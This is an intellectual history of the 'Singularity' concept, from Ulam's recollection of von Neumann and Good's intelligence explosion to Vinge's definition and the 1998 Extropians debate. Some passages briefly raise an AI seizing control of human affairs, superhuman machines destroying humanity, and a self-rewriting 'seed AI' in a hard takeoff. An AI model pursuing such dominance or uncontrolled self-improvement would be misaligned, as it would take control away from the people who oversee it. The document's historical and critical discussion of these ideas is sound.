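# Why the Singularity was defined as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and whether it is a cognitive or a social event

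## What did "singularity" mean before it meant superhuman intelligence, and what is the dispute about?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology creates minds more intelligent than any human, changing the course of history. The American mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge set out this meaning in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He named the creation of "greater-than-human intelligence", also called superhuman, transhuman or smarter-than-human intelligence, as the cause of the change. Not everyone uses "Singularity" in Vinge's sense. The glossary of the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, lists meanings ranging from a period of rapid change to the arrival of a mind more intelligent than any human.

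Vinge's definition makes the Singularity a cognitive event, the creation of something that thinks better than people do. One could object that nothing singular has happened until people live and work differently, which would make it a social event. The earliest known use of the word for a break in human history, by two mathematicians, is closer to the social view.

### A point where the model stops working

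In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well, most simply because it has no finite value there. For example, 1/x grows without bound as x shrinks towards 0, and is undefined at 0. Growth over time can also produce a singularity in this strict sense, but acceleration alone is not enough. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size follows an exponential curve, which gets ever steeper but has a finite value on every date. If a quantity x instead grows in proportion to the square of its size, so that dx/dt = kx², the solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)), which goes to infinity as the time t approaches the finite date T.

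Singularities also appear in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, where the equations for a black hole give infinite curvature at its centre. Physicists commonly take this as a sign that the theory fails there and must be replaced by a better one, rather than as evidence that the curvature is really infinite. A population or an economy cannot become infinite either, so if an equation for one of them reaches infinity at a date T, it will probably have stopped describing that population or economy by then.

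The limit on prediction is the part of the idea that applies best to history. Vinge called the Singularity a point at which "our old models must be discarded". Taken that way, the word describes a limit on forecasting as much as an event. We can call this limit a prediction horizon, the point beyond which people living now cannot usefully forecast. It need not involve a superior mind, since a large enough war or plague might also create one.

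### Ulam's recollection of von Neumann

John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory and helped design early electronic computers, died in February 1957. In an obituary for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". Ulam wrote that these seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", and that human affairs could not go on in their familiar form after it.

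That sentence is the only evidence, and it is a paraphrase. Ulam did not date the conversation or make clear which of the two men chose the word. In Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), an exchange of letters about the obituary, he apologised to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for a hasty and uncorrected first draft. That draft already contained the remark, which was printed almost word for word.

Ulam's passage names technology and the mode of human life side by side, and it is "human affairs" that could not continue. He did not mention a superior intellect. The sentence just before it in the obituary describes von Neumann's fear that civilisation might come to value abstract science less because the interests of humanity may change. In that context, the conversation is about what people will do and care about. Vinge quoted the passage as a forerunner but added that von Neumann seemed to be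 thinking of "normal progress", not the creation of superhuman intellect.

*Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), an essay von Neumann published in his lifetime, supports the same reading. It argues that the accelerating industrial revolution had run into an absolute limit in the first half of the twentieth century. Industry had expanded safely because it always had more territory to spread over and larger political units to work within. That room was running out, and this, rather than technical progress itself, set the limit. The essay, as reproduced on the website organism.earth, describes the crisis as a conflict between the new technology and "geographical and political units and concepts".

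Still, von Neumann's singularity may not have been purely social. Ulam also reported that von Neumann spent his last years on a theory of automata and took a close interest in the nervous system, so the idea of machine minds was familiar to him. Ulam's obituary of him doesn't connect that work to the remark, but it doesn't rule out a connection either.

The adjective "essential" may also matter. In the theory of complex functions, an essential singularity is worse than a point where a function simply goes to infinity. Near z = 0, the function e^(1/z) does not approach any value, finite or infinite, and in every neighbourhood of that point, however small, it takes every complex value except zero. Ulam may have meant this or may just have meant "fundamental". A page later he wrote that von Neumann's great knowledge of ancient history shaped his view of future events by "a sort of analytic continuation",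 which is the procedure for extending a function from a region where it is known into one where it is not. Ulam did not link the two images, but they fit together well, because analytic continuation cannot supply a value at an essential singularity, just as extending the past into the future would fail at a singularity in history.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument that later gave the Singularity its cognitive meaning came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for it:

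1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
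5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

Good left some of the reasoning between the third and fourth steps to the reader. Humans designed the first machine, so if it designs better than they do, it can presumably design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, but it does not determine how large each improvement will be. If each new machine brought only half the improvement of the one before it, the total improvement would never exceed twice the first, however many machines were built, and the explosion would die away.

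That is why "unquestionably" has drawn criticism. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) defended the importance of Good's thesis but treated the return on reinvested intelligence as an open problem. He quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who sees the key issue as whether a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good offered no measurement of this in 1965, when there was nothing to measure.

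The second step has a further difficulty that matters for the whole dispute. Good compared his machine with individuals ("any man however clever"), but engineers design computers in teams, using tools from other firms and methods from earlier generations. Such a group has a collective intelligence, a capacity to solve problems that one can ascribe to the group as a single system, and a machine might outdo every engineer individually without outdoing the industry. A defender of Good can answer that a machine able to "far surpass" the best human at everything could be copied, and that the copies would form an industry of their own. That answer is reasonable, but it brings in organisation and hardware as well as the quality of one mind.

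Good replied to two objections. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would not be worth building, because people can produce human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good agreed that such a machine would be poor value, but thought it fairly probable that whoever could build it could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good answered that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead.

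He also considered how ultraintelligent machines would affect society. He expected them to "create social problems" and perhaps to solve them, along with problems that microbes and men had created. To estimate the value of one machine, he started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. A machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but he noted that its value could be positive or negative, because it might improve humanity's chances of survival or make humanity redundant. Until it arrived, he thought, the best intellectual feats would probably come from people and machines working very closely together. He concluded that the explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way". He thought this was more likely than not to happen within the twentieth century, but the century ended without an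 ultraintelligent machine.

So Good's cause is cognitive, and the consequence he cared about is largely social. He was not the first to foresee something of this kind. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, lists Turing's 1951 warning that thinking machines would soon outstrip our feeble powers, and a 1959 paper in which Good already described the explosion. Good did not call it a singularity. People later applied that older word to his newer argument. Bostrom (2005) wrote in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that von Neumann seemed to allude to some discontinuity that would follow from fast technological change, whereas "nowadays" the term often stands for the more specific prediction that self-improving AI will bring radical change within a very short time.

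### Transhumans and transhumanists

The people who took up the idea most eagerly called themselves transhumanists. Vita-More, in *Transhuman and Transhumanism*, traced the word to Dante, who coined an Italian verb for going outside the human condition. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, used "transhuman" as short for "transitional human", someone on the way from humanity to whatever comes next. His signs of a transhuman included prostheses and heavy use of telecommunications, but also a cosmopolitan outlook, constant travel and the rejection of traditional family values. Bostrom remarked that nobody ever explained why such habits bring a person closer to posthumanity. For FM-2030, then, a transhuman was partly a social type. Science-fiction writers used the adjective for something beyond the human altogether, as in a line about "transhuman treasure" that the Historical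 Dictionary of Science Fiction cites from Vinge's story "The Blabber" (1988). This stronger sense is the one that matters when someone defines the Singularity by transhuman intelligence.

Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. The movement took shape in California around Max More and Tom Morrow, who launched the magazine *Extropy* (their metaphorical opposite of entropy) in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. According to Bostrom, who took part, the Institute's most important project was perhaps its Extropians mailing list. Regulars in the mid-1990s included the economist Robin Hanson, the computer scientist Hal Finney and Anders Sandberg, later a neuroscience student. They tried out ideas there that had not yet reached books or journals, and argued a good deal about what their terms should mean, including "Singularity".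 In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) judges that the movement's core argument concerns the human mind or consciousness, more than the bodily enhancements for which it is better known. If he is right, transhumanists were always likely to welcome a definition of the Singularity based on intelligence.

### Four questions inside one

The question of whether the Singularity is a cognitive or a social event combines at least four questions, so two people can disagree about it while talking about different things.

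One question is what must happen for the Singularity to have occurred. For Vinge, technology must create a greater-than-human intelligence. Under the older usage, it would be enough that human affairs as we know them could not continue, whatever the reason. These definitions cover only what counts as the Singularity, not how it will unfold.

Vinge's definition leaves open whether the new intelligence would belong to a single machine, a single enhanced brain, or a group. He listed several routes to greater-than-human intelligence, including large computer networks that might "wake up" together with their users, and a network that includes its users is already a kind of society. Yudkowsky likewise chose "agency" over "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. So someone can hold that intelligence defines the event and still expect to find that intelligence in an organisation.

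Accounts of the singularity also differ on what drives progress. In Good's, progress comes from designers who are each better than the last. But output and invention can also speed up because there are more workers, more capital or more exchange of ideas, even if nobody is any smarter. Yudkowsky drew this distinction firmly. His example was a model by Hanson in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains. Hanson calculated that the world economy might double within months once computer owners could freely turn their machines into skilled labour. But his model contains no agent smarter than any existing human, so it describes an economic speed-up without an intelligence explosion.

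The last question is how quickly daily life, industry and politics change once the new intelligence exists. Yudkowsky compared two scenarios. In the first, no single AI matters much in an economy of seven billion people. AIs take over a growing part of the world's mental work, and growth speeds up at a pace set by the world's institutions and supply chains, slowly enough that humans have some chance to react. In the second, a single AI sets the pace by rewriting its own software or getting far more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory, and it soon has technology that nobody else has.

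Whether the Singularity is a cognitive or a social event is a separate question from how quickly its effects would spread. Suppose that a laboratory switches on a machine that surpasses every human scientist, and that within a day it designs a drug that stops Alzheimer's disease. On Vinge's definition the Singularity has occurred, because a mind greater than any human's now exists. But the disease develops slowly, so doctors must follow patients in trials for years before they know whether the drug works. Regulators must also review the results, factories must make the pills and governments must decide who pays. An observer could consistently hold that the event was cognitive and that society set the pace of its effects. Another could consistently hold that the Singularity occurs only once human affairs have changed beyond recognition, and that one machine, acting alone, could change them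 that much in a week.

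## Why did Vinge make greater-than-human intelligence the defining feature?

Vinge defined the Singularity by greater-than-human intelligence for three reasons. He thought that greater minds would make progress much faster, that progress would eventually stall without them, and that people could neither foresee nor understand what they would do. He first encountered the idea as a practical problem in writing fiction, and later made it a definition.

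### From fiction to a definition

In *Vernor Vinge*, an interview in the science-fiction magazine Lightspeed, Vinge recalled that the first story he sold was about intelligence amplification, which means using computers or biology to raise natural intelligence instead of building a separate AI. He seems to have meant "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), whose hero, according to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!*, is a surgically altered chimpanzee with human intelligence. Readers can follow a chimpanzee as clever as they are, but a person whose intelligence had been raised by the same amount would be much harder to write about. Vinge came to think that this difficulty affected science fiction as a whole.

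Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference. The other speakers included the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and two science-fiction writers. Vinge said that human-level AI would shake the world, but whatever followed a superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". He later thought the term was his only real contribution that day, since the idea of superhuman AI went back at least to the 1950s.

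In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge called a short opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of Omni his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that "we will soon create intelligences greater than our own" and that human history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He called the transition "intellectual", so his Singularity was a cognitive event from the start. He also complained that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids the problem differently. According to the SF Encyclopedia, its characters use a field that suspends time to skip the period in which the Singularity seems to have happened.

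Ten years after the Omni piece, NASA asked Vinge for a talk on the subject. In the resulting paper, he wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and explained his reasoning at length.

### The argument from simulation

Vinge explained the power of greater minds by comparing ways of solving problems:

1. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Natural selection has no way to test a variation in advance, so the world itself must run the trial.
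2. Humans can model the world in their heads and ask "what if?". They therefore solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection.
3. Technology will soon create the means to run such simulations much faster still.
4. The resulting era will differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower animals.
5. Progress will probably include the creation of even more intelligent minds, at ever shorter intervals.

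If the climate turns cold, natural selection can produce thicker fur only over many generations, as animals with thin fur die. But a person can imagine the coming winter, work out that a sheepskin would keep out the cold, and sew a coat before the first snow.

If this is right, intelligence matters more than any single invention because inventions come from it. Unlike a better engine, a greater mind changes who does the inventing. Vinge made much the same point in a 2001 interview, which the dictionary also quotes, saying that after the Singularity "the creative impetus would not be from us".

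The step from faster simulation to greater minds is weak. An engineer who models an aircraft wing on an ordinary computer already has faster simulation without a greater mind. A simulation must also be accurate to replace trial and error, and people usually have to test a model against the world before they can trust it.

In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the argument on the Extropians mailing list, after Hanson had gathered comments from thirteen writers and Vinge had answered each. Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as the processors that do the thinking get faster, and he thought history counted against this. Progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years in which human brains ran no faster. Computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress.

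Finney doubted that Vinge had such a simple relationship in mind. He suggested that primitive simulation tools might make little difference until they passed some threshold, and that the world's computers might still have too little power to matter compared with human brains. Within a few decades, computers would dominate the combined total. Hanson answered that even then, at existing rates of growth, computing power would double perhaps every two years, which might be too slow for the scenario Vinge described. Finney's threshold reconciles the argument with the historical record, but he did not say what the threshold was.

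Vinge did not think speed alone was enough. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that only runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", one that is better in kind, and he doubted that a thousand years of a speeded-up dog's thoughts would add up to any human insight. His comparison with animals depends on minds that are better in kind, but the premise about simulation supports only faster ones.

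### Stent's golden age

Just after quoting Ulam's recollection of von Neumann, Vinge wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". A fuller text of the paper, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), refers at this point to *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), in which the biologist Gunther Stent predicted the end of progress.

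Vinge also considered how the Singularity might fail to happen. At a workshop on thinking machines in August 1992, most participants expected computer hardware to match the human brain within ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believe, which could leave the computers of the day ten billion times too weak to match the brain. In that case, Vinge reasoned, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody would manage to automate the design work needed to improve it further. People would have some very powerful machines and would probably think of the period as a golden age, but nothing would ever "wake up", and the period would also be "an end of progress".

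According to Vinge, Stent himself wrote that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset his projections of stagnation. This gives Vinge only limited support, because something else might also prevent stagnation. To justify defining the Singularity by greater minds alone, Vinge needed to show that nothing else would prevent it.

His argument for that was about complexity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the commentators in 1998, argued that nanotechnology (building things with molecular precision) would not bring a singularity by itself, because complex machines would still be so hard to design. Vinge agreed, replying that tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off, as in Stent's golden age.

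He even proposed a law for such a world, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. In Vinge's Counterpoint, the greatest possible effectiveness E of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness H of its hardware:

E = c log H

Here c is a constant. Squaring H would only double E. If H doubled every two years, E would rise by the same amount, c log 2, each time, so exponential growth in hardware would bring only linear growth in what people could do with it.

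Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of a software system's effectiveness. But he suggested watching how programmers built large systems. If they kept using deterministic "software engineering", he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to "non-deterministic, biological approaches", he thought the Singularity was probably coming. The neural networks behind today's AI fit the second description fairly well, because engineers train them on examples instead of writing each rule.

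The same barrier appears in his fiction. In his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, superhuman intelligence is impossible in certain regions of the galaxy. In one of them, the Slow Zone, plenty of interesting things happen, but technical progress always stops within a few hundred years, and people look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams".

Hanson saw no reason to expect such a barrier. One person can handle only so much complexity, but groups already understand things and run systems that no single member could. If Hanson is right, ordinary progress might eventually make human affairs unrecognisable without any greater mind, which would be a singularity in von Neumann's sense but not in Vinge's.

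Vinge's phrase "never properly absorbed" raises another difficulty, because it is societies that absorb new riches, and he did not explain why greater minds would help. Such minds might take over the work themselves, or they might produce inventions even faster while the institutions that had to absorb them stayed just as slow. Finney thought laboratories might one day produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, causing a "social shear" in which some people pushed ahead, others hung back and others tried to hold society together. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could put to use.

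### The wall across the future

Vinge's remaining reason was the prediction horizon, the point beyond which people cannot foresee the future. In his view, writers of "hard" science fiction noticed it before most people did, because they try to work out in detail what technology may do. They had once been able to set incomprehensible futures millions of years away, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" close ahead. Even interplanetary empires, not just galactic ones, now seemed to belong to an age beyond humanity.

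A great war or plague could also make the future unpredictable, so Vinge needed to explain what is special about greater minds. His clearest explanation is a thought experiment in the Lightspeed interview. If a time machine brought Mark Twain into the twenty-first century, he would meet many things he had never foreseen, but someone could explain them to him, and Vinge guessed that he would catch up within a day or two. Nobody could explain our world to a goldfish. People can understand a war, a plague or the unexpected consequences of past inventions once they have seen them, but the consequences of superhuman intelligence would stay beyond us even after they had happened. This is a stronger claim than unpredictability, and it depends on a difference between minds.

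Vinge also thought a world of greater minds would be strange because those minds might not be separate and stable like ours. People exchange thoughts slowly, through speech and writing, so each mind is largely cut off from the rest. Superhuman minds could communicate much faster, and they might copy and merge pieces of themselves, or grow and shrink to suit the problem. He argued that our ideas of good and evil depend on minds being isolated and staying the same. Contracts, votes and wages depend on this too, so a change in the nature of minds could undo social arrangements as well as moral ones.

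Vinge made clear in 1998 that he did not expect anything to become infinite, although he had written in 1993 of "an exponential runaway". The only idea he had borrowed from general relativity was that of a place where a simple model fails. He thought the greatest weakness of the name "singularity" was probably its suggestion of infinity, which has misled some people, and he liked another commentator's alternative, "the transcendence".

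### Is the essence the superhumanity or the runaway?

In the 1993 paper, Vinge called two different things the "essence" of the Singularity. He named "the superhumanity" next to the quotation from Ulam, and the "intellectual runaway", in which greater minds create still greater ones, in the passage on the golden age.

Greater-than-human intelligence and a runaway can occur separately. A laboratory might build a mind that surpasses every human but cannot design anything better than itself, so no runaway would follow. Hanson's economy of emulated brains comes close to the opposite case, an economic runaway without smarter minds, though Vinge would have counted the emulations as weakly superhuman if they ran faster than biological brains.

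The paper as a whole supports defining the Singularity by greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge named the creation of greater-than-human minds as the "precise cause" of the change. He was more tentative about runaway progress, writing only that there "seems no reason why" progress would not involve creating still more intelligent minds.

Vinge was clearer in his replies of 1998. Bostrom had pointed out that people used "the singularity" for at least three separate claims, which he labelled Verticality (extremely fast progress), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. He asked whether there would have been a singularity if superintelligence arrived and progress became extremely fast, but the future proved predictable. He regarded this as a purely verbal question, though one that people needed to settle to avoid misunderstanding one another. Vinge did not answer it directly, but he called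 Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. The creation of a greater-than-human mind would therefore count as the Singularity even if that mind changed the world only slowly.

### Would the future really be unknowable?

In Vinge's earlier conversations about the Singularity, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human's. The commentators of 1998 more often attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. In *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 2010), a Wired interview from about 1995, he had called his own vision "very narrow" but also said that things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point".

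Hanson objected that the comparison with goldfish fails. Goldfish cannot understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, but humans have general language and reasoning, which let them grasp almost anything explained in enough detail. People may therefore be able to understand a greater mind even though goldfish cannot understand people. Hanson also thought that computer science, psychology and related fields already told us a good deal about what other minds might be like. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee the further ahead one looked, as it always had, without a sharp horizon.

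Finney argued that even insects deal with people better than the analogy suggests. They probably understand nothing in our sense, but their instincts contain a working model of the world that includes people. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived around people. Similarly, we might predict some simple aspects of what superhuman minds do without coming close to understanding their thoughts. Our predictions would still be limited, just as a cockroach's instincts do not help it foresee a new pesticide.

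Bostrom noted that calling the world after the Singularity "unknowable" is a strong claim, because it means that nobody could find out about that world, however hard they tried, and so nobody would have any reason to try to steer towards a good outcome. He thought that some knowledge was available. A superintelligence would probably have the values its makers gave it, and anyone who knew those values could predict roughly what kind of world it would create, even without being able to imagine life there. This rests on the large assumption that the makers do not make a serious mistake.

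The physicist Michael Nielsen treated prediction as a matter of probabilities. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people could reasonably think it very likely. Nielsen argued that forecasters could at least rule some things out. The laws of physics appear to forbid signals faster than light, and mathematicians have proved that certain problems have no efficient solution. Those limits would apply to any mind, however intelligent. He was much less sure that anyone could predict how social, political and economic institutions would develop, since people forecast them badly even now. His argument therefore helps least with human affairs, the subject of Ulam's original remark.

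Another member of the list, Michael Lorrey, thought the wall would keep receding. As people became more intelligent they would see further ahead, so the Singularity would be a horizon that nobody ever reached. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see it more as a horizon. But he preferred "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and he was not sure the same person would still exist afterward. He compared this to an early embryo growing into a child, for which "horizon" seemed to him the wrong word.

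In his reply to Hanson, Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against the view that people could understand greater minds in a general way. He retreated to what he called a "mild form" of his claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and less knowable. His intuition still favoured the strong form, but over the previous five or ten years he had found "a more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no cleverer than a person, and that its extra ability might lie in processes below awareness. Such a mind would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition, which he found "fairly imaginable".

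He also changed his mind about why we have found no aliens. In the Wired interview he had suggested that advanced civilisations might become too weird for anyone to interact with, but by 1998 he thought self-destruction was a better explanation. He never entirely gave up the strong claim, though, and he used the goldfish analogy again in the Lightspeed interview more than a decade later.

Once unknowability becomes a matter of degree, it can no longer be used to date the Singularity, because the future may be less knowable for some people than for others, and a little less knowable each year. The creation of the first greater-than-human mind would at least happen at a particular time, if people can agree on what counts as one.

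### The two points of 1998

Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the list dated 16 September, reduced his position to two points:

1. The creation of superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for another few years.
2. Superhuman intelligence would lead to forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Neither point concerns speed, which Vinge treated separately. He saw three broad possibilities: no recognisable Singularity, a "soft" takeoff lasting years or decades, or a "hard" takeoff lasting hours to months. A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level to far greater intelligence. He called betting on such things "really foolish", but he thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely, through systems made up of many small networked parts. The next most likely outcome was that there would be no Singularity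 because people would never learn to manage complex software.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, replied within the hour and conceded that he had failed to bring order to a scattered discussion by concentrating on the ideas of Vinge, the person most associated with the word. It now seemed to him that Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast the changes would follow, but they were not part of his concept, and Hanson complained that Vinge would not elaborate on them or defend them.

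This was a little unfair, since Vinge had given reasons for expecting rapid change, and his definition does exclude some very big changes, such as widespread nanotechnology without a greater mind. But Hanson was right that the two points leave little for an economist to test. If a superhuman mind appeared and the world economy kept growing at three per cent a year, neither point would be refuted.

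## How did the early transhumanists define it, and why did they disagree?

People still meant different things by "the Singularity" after Vinge defined it. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on the idea, because he found that conversations about it ranged too widely to examine any one claim closely. Thirteen commented, and several of them meant something other than the creation of a greater mind. Some meant the speed of technological change, some the limits of prediction, and others what would happen to people or to society.

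### Transcension, inflexion point and prediction horizon

Anders Sandberg had already sorted the meanings in circulation into three. The Australian writer Damien Broderick passed on the list in his own commentary:

- In a **transcension**, people become more than human. They augment themselves or upload their minds into computers, and turn into something completely different and unknowable.
- The **inflexion point** is the moment when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow down.
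- The **prediction horizon**, or wall, is the date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what is going on.

The transcension comes closest to Vinge's Singularity, but it concerns what happens to people. If a laboratory built a superhuman AI and every human mind stayed as it was, Vinge's Singularity would have occurred without a transcension. Sandberg thought the transcension was the most dangerous of the three versions because it was the most overwhelming. People who accepted it tended to end discussions by declaring that nobody could predict anything beyond that point, and many of them felt helpless because it seemed destined.

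The inflexion point is easiest to see on an S-shaped curve such as the logistic function, x = K/(1 + e^(−rt)), where K is a ceiling and r sets the pace. Growth in x is fastest at K/2, halfway to the ceiling, and then slows. The Extropians' FAQ once defined the Singularity this way, as the time when technological development would be at its fastest. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, objected that nothing seemed to follow from this definition and that the moment had no other interest. Nobody could recognise the moment of fastest progress until progress had slowed, and a later spurt might show that the slowdown had been temporary.

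Broderick's definition combined the speed of progress with the limit on prediction. He called the event "the Spike", the title of his 1997 book, because a graph of progress against time would shoot up like one. He took Vinge to mean only that people could not confidently forecast future technology. He mentioned dates from 2020 to 2050, but said nobody really knew when the Spike would come or how steep it would be. He wanted people to discuss it early because those who waited might lose the chance to influence it.

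Another commentator, Peter McCluskey, wanted to rename the Singularity. He valued the idea because it jolted people out of assuming that the future will unfold at a steady pace, and he thought they should expect an S-shaped curve instead. But he thought the mathematical term encouraged people with apocalyptic leanings to expect a square wave, which jumps instantly from one level to another. He suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension". Vinge liked "the transcendence" but noted that people sometimes associate it with religious transformations, so the new name might have had the same problem.

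### A horizon that depends on the observer

A definition based on prediction has to specify whose predictions count. In September 1997, a member of the Extropians list wrote that he used "Singularity" as Vinge did, for the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Another member replied, in a thread called *Black Goo*, that such a Singularity would depend on who was observing and when. Anyone who could make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, this member argued, would not experience a Singularity, even amid immensely accelerated change and an explosion of computing power. The same member proposed calling the limit on prediction "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the upheaval itself, even if it proved predictable.

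Alexander Chislenko, one of Hanson's thirteen commentators, welcomed the relativity criticised in this objection. He preferred the name "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, allows many points of entry, and suggests a position that always recedes. He thought most people had already reached it, because nobody had an adequate model of how modern civilisation was developing and most people had never tried to understand it. To them, he argued, a future full of cleverer people and machines would be about as confusing as the present and would differ only in its speed of change.

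Chislenko also distrusted any definition that relied on a growth curve. People had been excited first by population growth, then by energy consumption, then by expansion into space, and then by computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history seemed to lead up to the explosion of that one quantity. Population growth and energy consumption both slowed, and people turned from space to computers before expansion into space could slow too. He recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He also thought faster hardware would not be enough. If programmers could model the intelligence of a small insect, a million times more memory and speed would give them only "a lot of very fast insects".

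These criticisms weaken a definition of the Singularity based on speed more than they weaken Vinge's, which does not depend on any curve continuing. But the Concept Horizon cannot replace Vinge's definition, because it describes how well a particular person keeps up with the world, not an event in history. A chip designer and a shepherd would reach it decades apart.

### Power and wisdom as the essential feature

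Bostrom's three labels (Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability) separate claims that the other writers often combined. He regretted that some people had made Unpredictability part of the definition, because it created "a mental block". He did not choose a definition, but his examples favoured superintelligence. He thought nanotechnology alone would not bring a singularity, but superintelligence alone might. He did not think anyone would turn the Earth into a giant computer within days, but important features of the world could still change radically in a very short time, especially if those features include experiences and intelligent processing. If they do, the arrival of a greater mind would itself be an important change in the world, even before anything changed in industry or daily life.

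Michael Nielsen thought that Vinge's Singularity also required a "Dominant AI" that seizes control of every area in which humans care about being dominant. He found this highly questionable, because very intelligent beings may have neither the desire nor the ability to rule others. He gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Superintelligent machines might also occupy a separate niche, much as humans and bacteria can both reasonably be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what one means by dominant. Nielsen was adding to Vinge's idea, since neither of Vinge's two points mentions control. Dominance is a relation between groups, so a Singularity defined by it would be a social event.

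The novelist David Brin came closer still to a social definition. He foresaw, as one possible future, a singularity or "phase shift" to "a higher and more knowledgeable society". He believed it was coming partly because the alternative seemed too awful, since he thought weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that humanity needed to become saner and wiser fast to survive. Vinge replied that his own version of the singularity was "a limited notion", and that unfortunately it did not rule out side effects such as the destruction of humanity. Vinge's Singularity could lead to a war between superhuman machines that killed everyone, which would hardly fit Brin's future of greater wisdom.

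### Yudkowsky's changing definition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught AI researcher who took the idea more personally than anyone else on the list, changed his definition at least twice in about four years. The *FAI FAQ draft*, an introduction to AI safety that its author put online for comment, dates his essay *Staring into the Singularity* to 1996. In a passage that Hanson quoted to the list in 1998, the essay began from the observation that computer speeds double every couple of years, and continued roughly as follows:

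1. Suppose that computers equal to humans do the research. They take two years to double the speed of computers.
2. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take them only one calendar year.
3. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three months, and so on.

The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, after which the speed would be infinite. Yudkowsky remarked that mathematicians call such a function a singularity. At this stage he was using the word in its strict mathematical sense, for the shape of a curve.

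Leitl (1996) objected to the curve at once. In a November reply on the Extropians list, he denied that computer power doubled every two years at all, since memory speed was hardly rising and development came in jumps. Hanson later added that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in hardware's doubling time, so more thinking did not reliably mean faster doubling. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback and that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever.

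In his own 1998 commentary, he wrote that "runaway positive feedback defines the Singularity". He described two forms. In the slow form, which he called Horizon, technology raises intelligence and intelligence improves technology. Wealth grows, "social fabrics rupture", and the process can last a generation. In the fast form, which he called Transcend, a "seed AI" (a program able to improve its own design) rewrites itself repeatedly, perhaps within a fraction of a second.

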